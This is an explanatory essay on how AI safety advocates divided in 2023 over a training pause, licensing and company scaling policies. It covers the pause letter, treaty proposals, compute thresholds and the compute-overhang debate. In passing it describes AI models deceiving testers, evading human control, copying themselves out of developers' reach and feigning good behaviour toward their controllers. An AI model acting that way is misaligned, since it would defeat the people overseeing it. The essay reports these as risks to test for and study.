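# How AI safety advocates divided in 2023 over a pause, licensing and scaling policies

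## What AI safety advocates agreed on in 2023, and where they parted

AI safety advocates are the people and groups who pressed for action in 2023 because they thought advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They included university professors, staff of small nonprofits, bloggers, philanthropists, and executives of the companies building the technology. They agreed on the danger, and largely on which AI systems it would come from and what the warning signs might be, but they disagreed about what to ask for. Some wanted developers to stop training more powerful systems, temporarily or permanently. Others wanted a public authority to license such training, or put their hopes in written commitments by the companies about when they would stop voluntarily.

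### Frontier models, training compute and dangerous-capability evaluations

Most of the proposals concerned frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best of their time. In the spring of 2023 that meant GPT-4, the newest model from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and whatever came next. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy institutes, narrowed the term to highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a new biological weapon or evading human control. The definition covers possible dangers because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a model will pick up in training, so a rule that required proof of danger would take effect only once the dangerous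 model existed. It leaves out narrow systems, even alarming ones, such as a drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. A program like that does one foreseeable thing, so a more specific law can deal with it.

Regulators and companies also needed a way to pick out such a model before anyone knew what it could do, and the usual answer was to count the calculations used to train it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data, and training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order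 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government, would keep some 10,000 of these chips busy for a year. Few organisations can pay for that, so the rule spares small developers. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

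A compute threshold is still a crude measure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less informative over time. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, not for deciding what developers must then do. Sara Hooker, a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, later questioned whether compute tracks risk well enough even for that. The American threshold was also well above the models of its day. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed it when that paper appeared, more than a year after the order.

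The closer look after the filter is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do a specified harmful thing. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine capabilities to test for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, giving workable instructions for a bioweapon, deceiving people, and spreading copies of itself beyond the developer's control. They defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They proposed that developers test the smaller models that precede a large training run, then test the large model at intervals during training. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued aims its developers never intended. A second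 set of tests would examine how likely the model is to behave that way.

Shevlane and colleagues thought that a bad test result should lead the developer to delay or pause training, and that under mature regulation an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run before it went ahead. They also expected company policies to build on the tests. Their May 2023 paper thus included pauses, permits and companies' own rules. Its authors included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who could agree on these proposals still disagreed about who should have the power to stop a training run, and about what developers should do while the tests were poor and no regulator existed.

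### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The argument ran its course in under a year.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- **29 March:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs.
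- **1 May:** Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, says that he has left Google so that he can speak freely about the risks.
- **4 May:** Heads of AI companies meet Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee and supports licensing.
- **25 May:** Microsoft publishes a policy blueprint that includes licences for the most capable models.
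- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- **6 July:** *Frontier AI Regulation* appears.
- **21 July:** The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- **25 July:** Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testify before the same subcommittee.
- **8 September:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish an outline for an AI law with a licensing body.
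- **19 September:** Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy.
- **October:** Advocates argue in public over whether such policies help or harm their cause.
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signs the executive order with the 10²⁶ reporting line.
- **1–2 November:** The British government hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.

### One sentence, many signatures

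Agreement peaked on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked people to endorse a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a pause, licensing, an agency or testing.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies (Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The chief executives of Google and Microsoft had not signed either, according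 to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), though 38 people from Google DeepMind had, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

Many of the most prominent signatories had not signed the pause letter two months before. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the new 22-word statement had little room for more nuance but did drop the call for a pause. He suspected that the statement appealed to company heads because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting anything they might want to do later.

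Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a more charitable explanation for the same omission. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks and how to prevent them, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wrote to reporters that people had to acknowledge the stakes before they could have a useful discussion of policy. I think both accounts can be true, because a broad coalition can sign a text that requires nobody to give anything up.

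The names on an early copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* show how broad the coalition was. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wanted the world to stop training large models, signed the same sentence as Altman, whose company was training them. Some signatories would have refused to sign a statement that included any of the year's concrete demands. Altman had already objected to a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little.

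Advocates understood the trade-off between detail and support. In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, one person observed that the more a text contains, the more likely it is that someone whose signature you want will disagree with it. Another doubted that the signatories had the same danger in mind when they read "risk of extinction". A third gave some support for that doubt, reporting that the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, had since published something like a retraction, in which he explained that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not to the word "extinction". The list of signatories is good evidence that many eminent people would sign a grave warning, but weaker evidence that they understood the threat in the same way, and no evidence of what they wanted Congress to do.

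### Three demands

**A pause** is a temporary halt to the training of more powerful models, meant to last for a set time or until some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute asked for six months, and the protest group PauseAI campaigned for a halt by international agreement. Yudkowsky and MIRI took the most radical position, calling for a total stop with no planned end date.

**Licensing** would make it illegal to train or release certain models without permission from a public authority, which could later revoke that permission. Altman and Microsoft were its most visible supporters. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious, presenting it as one option among several and warning against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

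**A scaling policy** is a company's published rule on which capabilities require which protections and when the company would stop. The idea came from ARC Evals, the model-testing team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also argued for scaling policies.

| Demand | Who would halt training | When | Supporters who signed the extinction statement |
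|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or total stop | Companies jointly, or governments by a moratorium | Now, before a test shows danger | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre (Future of Life Institute); Yudkowsky and Soares (MIRI); Connor Leahy and Andrea Miotti (the AI company Conjecture) |
| Licensing | A public authority | When a developer does not meet the authority's conditions | Altman (OpenAI); Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
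| Scaling policy | The company itself | When tests show a stated capability and the matching protections are not ready | Amodei and Jared Kaplan (Anthropic); Christiano (Alignment Research Center); Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) |

The rows are positions, and many people held more than one. Bengio and Russell both signed the pause letter, and in July both spoke in favour of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's account of the hearing, *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI's chief executive asked for licences in May, and the company published its own scaling policy in December. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but argued that it would not be enough without government. Some versions of the demands are also compatible. A government could order a pause until it had a licensing office,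 and the office could then use tests from the companies' policies. The hard conflict is between a total stop and any rule that lets training continue under conditions, because those who wanted the stop did not believe that anyone knew which conditions would make training safe.

### Did the lack of one demand matter?

Some advocates suspected at the time that they were badly prepared for the public attention AI safety was receiving. In the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a researcher at an industry lab admitted being surprised by how suddenly the attention arrived. The researcher had expected demands to grow bolder gradually, as more people were persuaded, and wrote that with foresight the community should have had more "huge asks" ready. Another participant argued that nobody could have known years ahead which policies to ask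 for, and that any such plan would have become outdated. A third disagreed that the community had been unprepared, citing sympathetic press coverage, signatures from famous scientists and British government funding for safety research. In this participant's view, only someone who would accept nothing less than a strict international treaty could call the year a failure.

These are participants' impressions, and they support different conclusions. It is more useful to test the narrower claim that the lack of one clear demand reduced the advocates' influence on lawmakers. That claim is true only if lawmakers would have been willing to do more for a united movement, and if Yudkowsky, Altman and Christiano, or at least enough of the people around them, could have united on some demand. It isn't enough that the advocates disagreed and that Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023.

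## The demand for a pause, and its rival versions

The pause was the first of the three demands to reach a wide public. Its supporters disagreed among themselves about what it should involve, which bears on whether they could have united with anyone else.

### The letter and its policy brief

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The companies and independent experts would use the time to develop shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue.

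Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The Institute later wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that training compute was a good proxy for power and that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so its rivals could only have estimated whether their next models would use more.

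It was also unclear what would end the pause. The letter called for at least six months. Three weeks later, the Institute's brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described a pause lasting until companies had protocols to ensure safety, which might take far longer. The Institute had already conceded in the FAQs that the government measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

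The brief was for policymakers who wanted something to enact, and it made seven recommendations:

- independent auditing and certification
- regulation of access to computing power
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm caused by AI
- measures against leaks of models
- public money for safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

None of these recommendations is a moratorium, even though the letter had named one as the fallback. The recommendation on computing power comes closest. Governments would let a developer use large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment. They would also monitor data centres and regulate the chip supply chain so that the chips' built-in software could alert them to unauthorised large training runs. Under another recommendation, accredited auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before release.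 Overall, the brief proposed something close to a licensing regime.

### Bans by treaty

Yudkowsky had not signed the letter, although he granted in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. In the same article, cross-posted as *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, he called for shutting down all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI). AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* summarised the proposed halt as indefinite and worldwide. Yudkowsky wanted governments to cap training compute, lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, but that governments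 should be willing to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons.

PauseAI's version is more like ordinary arms control. In the October 2024 text of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system counted as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The agency would also have to approve much smaller training runs, from perhaps a billion parameters upwards. PauseAI urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause without waiting for the treaty, but it did not expect any country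 to do so for long while others continued.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also proposed a treaty. Their *Taking Control* (2023) combined a global cap on training compute with an international consortium for work on advanced AI. They then drafted articles for the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowing principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A related design used two compute thresholds. Training runs above the lower one would face mandatory reporting, monitoring and audits by national authorities, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default.

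| Proposal | Who must comply | Threshold | Enforcement | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | The few companies able to train such models; governments would step in if they did not pause | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no figure | Not specified | At least six months, for writing safety protocols |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone, including governments and militaries | A falling compute ceiling, with no figure | Tracking of all GPUs sold; force against outsiders | No planned end |
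| PauseAI (2024 text) | All UN member states | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's | International agency; chip tracking, inspections, energy monitoring, whistleblowers | Proof of safety and democratic control, which may never come |
| Miotti and Wasil | States that join the treaty | A "Moratorium Threshold" of training compute | Treaty obligations modelled on arms control | Policymakers' confidence that such systems are safe |

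The treaty versions had more in common with each other than with the letter. Their supporters generally wanted some way to tighten the compute limit over time. *Urging an international AI treaty*, another open letter, also asked for falling compute thresholds and a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The serious disagreement was about exceptions. Miotti and Wasil wanted to let an international body work on advanced AI, whereas Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions, because he did not think any institution knew how to survive building it.

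### Five positions in one debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a week of essays about an AI pause on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to find the most useful ways of doing good, and they have long funded and staffed AI safety work. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. They mostly agreed that a successful pause would involve governments banning new frontier models, monitoring advanced chips at home, and denying those chips to countries that refused to take part. Alexander sorted their views into five positions.

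The simple pause was what the letter requested, a halt of six months or so starting at once. Nobody in the debate would defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander called the letter a "watered-down compromise that nobody really supported", which people had signed to show support for one of the positions behind the compromise. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician and prominent signatory, said that signatories did not expect the pause to happen. A few dozen forum writers cannot speak for some 30,000 signatories, but the Institute itself acknowledged that not all of the signatories fully agreed with the letter. When the six months ran out on 22 September, the Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

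The Institute had nonetheless made a case for the simple pause in the FAQs. It believed that the companies would privately welcome a break but felt unable to take one while their competitors carried on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Biologists had also set a precedent in the 1970s, when they halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and then resumed. The debaters complained that six months was too short to matter. According to Alexander, most people thought the companies would need longer than that anyway to prepare their next big training run.

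A surgical pause would come later, just before AI became dangerous. Safety researchers can learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so a month of delay then would be more useful than a month now. The pause's length would depend on the West's lead. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years and still be first. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company proposed a similar conditional pause, triggered by test results. For example, if a model could do 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the danger would not arise. The researcher expected much wider support for this than for an immediate halt, because almost everyone accepts that people should not build a very dangerous system and nobody would have to give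 up anything they were already doing. But Alexander conceded that a pause could be hard to time, since people might not recognise the dangerous moment in advance or know how large the lead was. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a bad test result may have no agreement to act on when it arrives.

David Manheim and Thomas Larsen came closest to what Alexander called a regulatory pause, in which the halt gives time to build a regulator. Manheim had in mind something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would readily approve small systems and trivial reuses of existing ones and test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Alexander's argument for it concedes that regulators tend to stop a great many good things along with most of the bad ones. Americans get safe medicines, but they also get fewer new ones and face long, sometimes deadly delays.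 He considers that trade-off a poor one if the worst AI can do is produce more spam, but reasonable if AI might kill everybody.

Supporters of a total stop, including Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replied that a regulator's tests would fail when they mattered, since a sufficiently capable AI might deceive the testers or do its damage from inside the test environment. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with Manheim that large training runs had to pause and that countries should arrange this through a multilateral agreement. They disagreed about what should happen afterwards. Alexander doubted that even a total stop could last more than a few decades, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train powerful models on ordinary computers. When he put drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting model, its date for transformative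 AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed any pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argued that engineers make complicated things safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting them, and that a pause would interrupt this by confining safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, she pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that turned out to be useless or misleading.

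This precedent is weaker than it looks, because researchers in a pause that began in 2023 would have had GPT-4 to study, much more than theorists had in 2016. The few alignment researchers whom Alexander asked said they still had plenty to do with GPT-4, though he wanted a proper survey. Belrose also thought that training models to behave well was going fine. Several commenters answered that a model can learn to say pleasant things to the people who control it while having other goals. The participants did not settle this disagreement, and much of the rest of the debate depended on it. Manheim wrote afterwards that Belrose had convinced him that they disagreed mostly about predictions and hardly at all about values. People who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

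Manheim was also surprised by how badly the vocabulary had misled people. He thought many opponents had argued against something that supporters were not proposing. The activist Holly Elmore made a similar complaint to Alexander. She and PauseAI wanted a long pause during which researchers might solve the problem, governments might write effective rules, or humanity would at least stay alive if no solution existed. She thought Alexander had taken his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one from her opponents. Since even a sympathetic writer who had read the whole debate could misunderstand her position, it is not surprising that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accused pause advocates of being vague a few weeks later.

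### Compute overhang, with numbers

The most technical objection to a pause is that it could make progress more sudden. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, but nobody could use them for a larger training run. When the pause ended, companies would use all this extra computing power, called the compute overhang, at once. According to this argument, AI would then advance in one large step instead of several small ones, each of which people could study before the next.

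Suppose the largest training runs normally grow fivefold a year. If companies stop for six months and then return immediately to the old trend, their first new runs will be about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as large as the last ones before the pause. For a pause of *t* years, the jump is a factor of 5ᵗ. In her own calculation, Belrose considered only hardware. She assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, which gives a 16-fold increase in ten years.

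| Length of pause | Jump if runs return to a trend of 5x a year | Jump from cheaper hardware alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2x | 1.15x |
| 1 year | 5x | 1.3x |
| 2 years | 25x | 1.7x |
| 5 years | 3,125x | 4x |
| 10 years | about 10 million x | 16x |

The six-month pause proposed in the letter would create only a small overhang on either assumption. GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next-largest model of the time, according to an estimate the Institute cited in its brief. That was a far bigger step than 2.2x, and it came without any pause. GPT-4 also took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. At fivefold annual growth, a pause would have to last more than two and a half years to create an overhang of that size.

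For longer pauses, the answer depends heavily on which column is nearer the truth, and the left-hand one holds only under demanding conditions. Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of fivefold growth. The rest has to come mainly from larger budgets, so companies would have to keep buying chips at the old, accelerating rate for runs that the law forbids. Some would, to serve customers with existing models or to prepare for the end of the ban, but a long ban would presumably deter many investors. The assumption eventually becomes unrealistic, as the figure of ten million for a ten-year pause shows. Companies would also need to have the data and engineering for a run of that size already in place, so that they could use the hoarded chips straight away.

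A second assumption is that a sudden increase in compute produces a sudden and dangerous increase in ability. Belrose's case relies on this, but elsewhere in the same essay she argued that abrupt leaps are unlikely by default, because a model's abilities improve ever more slowly with each addition of compute. If she is right, a 2.2x jump should not be alarming, although a very large one still might be. But if better algorithms triple the value of each operation every year, and researchers keep finding them during the pause, the jump after six months becomes nearly fourfold.

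The last assumption is that governments lift the pause all at once. They could raise a compute limit in stages. Belrose replied that hardware would still become available faster than it would have without a pause. She also did not expect politicians to keep to a careful schedule, and she has a point there. Another answer is to restrict the hardware too. PauseAI's 2024 text raises the possibility of limiting advances in chips, and Yudkowsky wanted the clusters shut down from the start. This objection therefore applies less to the more extreme proposals, as long as they stay in force. The worst case would be a pause of several years that did not restrict chip production and then collapsed.

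### Rivals who do not pause

Those who pause also lose ground to everyone who keeps going. Alexander described the fear that America would stop while China continued, leaving China closer behind when America resumed. The same could happen among companies, since the ones that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. The Institute answered that six months is too short for others to catch up. This is plausible, but the Institute had also conceded that six months was too short for the government measures it wanted.

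Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented during the debate, worried about China for a less familiar reason than Chinese values or careless Chinese laboratories. He thought leading developers would find it easier to avoid racing near the end if they were few, on friendly terms and preferably in one country. He also thought two of the objections could combine. If the US government noticed China catching up, it might cancel the pause early and release the overhang at the worst possible time.

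Advocates of a pause usually replied that rivals could be persuaded to join it or denied chips. As precedents, Manheim cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and the treaties that had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe, another commenter, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history, since the great powers had all built the bomb. Manheim later admitted that Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had claimed. Belrose added that states gave up chemical weapons because they had little use for them, whereas advanced AI might be the most useful invention ever made.

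These are reasons to think a treaty is unlikely, but Alexander pointed out that they shouldn't stop anyone from trying for one, since a government can negotiate and then refuse to sign unless enough others do. That advice didn't help the many advocates in 2023 who wanted something to happen within the year.

### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett worried that if advocates pushed for a generic pause, they might get one that nobody could lift. He thought it would then either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need ever harsher international pressure to keep going as hardware got cheaper. Some moratoriums on technology have been short, like the one on recombinant DNA, but others began as temporary measures and became permanent. Barnett's examples included the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various restrictions on genetic engineering. Strict regulation also all but stopped the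 construction of nuclear plants in the United States for decades. He was more willing to consider a licensing system than a generic pause.

Alexander did not take the threat of a world dictatorship seriously, because the usual reason global treaties fail is that countries do not sign them or do not comply. He was less sure that a pause would end on time. He suggested that people a century ago would have been astonished to hear that California would one day more or less ban new housing without a police state, merely by making it tiresome to build. Barnett replied that, unlike a housing ban, an AI ban cannot tolerate exceptions, because stopping training in the United States does little good if developers can train in Switzerland.

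The harm from an overlong pause also depends on what one expects from a world without advanced AI. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50%, mainly because of engineered diseases and social decay. He could therefore favour a short, well-aimed pause and dread a permanent one. Elmore thought that Alexander had treated continued AI development as the default and had not faced the possibility that nobody would ever learn to control the technology. PauseAI considers that possibility and holds that if the problem has no solution, nobody should ever train such systems.

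### The pause that lobbying would actually produce

Belrose's essay ends with a list of ten harms that she expected if advocates persuaded one or more Western governments to impose a pause. Illegal laboratories would appear and rent computing power abroad. The least cautious researchers would move to companies in countries without a pause, whose governments would invest heavily in AI to get ahead. Safety research would need official permission. Legal companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by training models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year. When to lift the pause would become a culture war issue, and participating and non-participating countries would become hostile to each other, perhaps to the point of violence. The participants might also fight one another over when to end the pause.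 Progress in non-participating countries would set a deadline for lifting it, which would make it difficult to lift gradually.

Many of these harms depend on large parts of the world staying out of a pause, and Belrose assumed they would. Manheim and others objected that they were asking for an international agreement. She could answer that what advocates ask for matters little if lobbying in Washington or London produces something else. Her distinction between the ideal pause and the realistic one is probably the most useful part of the essay, and supporters of a treaty had no good reply to it in 2023. PauseAI's advice that individual countries "can and should" go first makes her scenario more likely.

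Some of the items are less convincing. PauseAI's definition has three alternative tests, so a company could not escape it just by using fewer parameters, though it could argue for a long time about what a model was "expected" to be able to do. The culture-war prediction applies to almost any important policy. Belrose also listed only the drawbacks of a pause, without estimating how likely each was or comparing them with what would happen if the companies kept racing. She later explained that a worldwide pause would not satisfy her either, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely. So no version of the demand, however clear, could have won her over.

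### Whether to take the case to the public

Elmore believed that AI safety advocates had neglected their best ally, the public. Effective altruists were used to working quietly with companies and regulators and had little experience with protests and advertising. She argued that the public in most Western countries dislikes AI and wants to stop it, which gives advocates power in a democracy. She also thought "Pause AI" was a simple request that people could not easily twist into something harmful. She led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco the same month. PauseAI has since cited polls in which between 64% and 69% of the American public supported a pause, though people who tell a pollster they favour one may never raise it with their representatives.

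The anonymous researcher who had argued for conditional pauses thought public pressure would do more harm than good. The researcher reasoned that a campaign can get only about five words across to the public, too few for "pause when a model passes these tests", so people would demand an immediate, unconditional pause, which the researcher considered the worse policy. Companies would respond by trying to look safe. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the teams doing difficult technical work that outsiders cannot judge. Governments would also act for appearances, much as they had when they banned plastic straws to look good on the environment. Once AI risk became controversial, legislators who might have cooperated quietly would no longer be able to.

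The researcher granted that public pressure would get more done, and called this a huge advantage. Activists could also play the "bad cop", so that moderates could use the pressure to obtain something more sensible. Elmore had made the same argument, describing an inside game and an outside game. The researcher agreed that this approach had worked for other movements, but thought it required a policy that was clearly right and easy to state, and did not believe AI safety had one. Quiet persuasion seemed to be working, since the heads of AI companies had signed the extinction statement and the British government had created a taskforce on frontier AI.

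An AI company employee has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the prediction about nuance is hard to dismiss, since campaigners did end up with the short, unconditional slogan. It is less clear that the quiet route had achieved much by then, because the extinction statement did not bind anyone. The researcher also mostly feared the effect of pressure on companies, where a few sincere people were already doing useful safety work, while Elmore was thinking about governments that had done almost nothing.

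### From six months to superintelligence

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, still described AI development as an out-of-control and unregulated race. The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of autumn 2025, called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental work) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

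The new demand fixes some defects of the old one. It sets no arbitrary period, and it states what would end the ban, which the letter did not do clearly. It is also not tied to GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so a limit at that level today would mean going back to weaker models. But it has no threshold. A regulator can measure training compute, whereas nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, and a company could endorse the principle and carry on with its next model. It is also unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. As with the extinction statement, some people support the demand because it leaves such questions open.

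Other groups have tried to fill in the details. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the FLOP used in training runs, track AI chips, check how they were used, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI. Under the published version, the halt would last until development could proceed without the risks the agreement is meant to prevent.

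The limits in such plans can be very low. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets developers train without approval only below 10²² FLOP, an amount a single A100 chip could perform in about a year at its rated speed. An international agency's executive council could grant special exemptions for runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, if two thirds of its members agreed. These exemptions depart from Yudkowsky's 2023 position, which allowed none.

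The conditional version has also survived. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty whose strongest measures would be conditional. In 2026, when some company leaders were themselves calling for the industry to pace AI development, Alexander returned to the subject in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, which discusses a mutual pause by the United States and China.

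If both countries stop, Americans have much less reason to fear losing their lead, because the rival they worry about most has stopped too. The compute overhang remains, as does Barnett's fear of a pause that nobody can end. The hardest practical question becomes how to verify compliance, which Fortune had raised about the original letter. Each government would have to let the other see enough of its chips and data centres to be confident that no secret training run was under way.

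## The demand for licences

Matthew Barnett, who feared that nobody could lift a pause once it began, was more willing to consider licences, and some company executives who opposed a halt asked for them. Governments already require licences for other dangerous work. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a business needs permission before it starts and must then report to the government and follow its rules. In most other industries, regulators punish companies after they have broken a rule. Supporters of licensing thought this would be too late for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

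### From application to revocation

Together, the 2023 proposals describe most of a licensing procedure, though none describes all of it. A hypothetical company that wants to train the largest model yet can illustrate how the procedure would work.

A company must find out before training starts whether it needs a licence. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted the legal definition to rest on facts about the planned run, such as its data, algorithms and training compute. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but it suits a licence to release better than a licence to train, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A law can also require a licence for particular uses, such as facial recognition or running a power grid. This covers weak models in dangerous uses but misses a powerful general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a specific use.

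To get permission to train, the company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, has assessed the risks of the run and keeps a register of safety incidents. It might also have to predict the model's abilities from experiments on small versions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety standards could also limit each increase in compute, by allowing only some multiple of the amount used for the largest model known to be safe. If the multiple were three and that model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, the next could take 3 × 10²⁶. If algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime, the limit would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁶, because each operation would achieve twice as much. A regulator could use the same rule to lift a pause in stages.

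Few industries need approval at the research stage, but there are precedents. Americans who test experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and admit inspectors.

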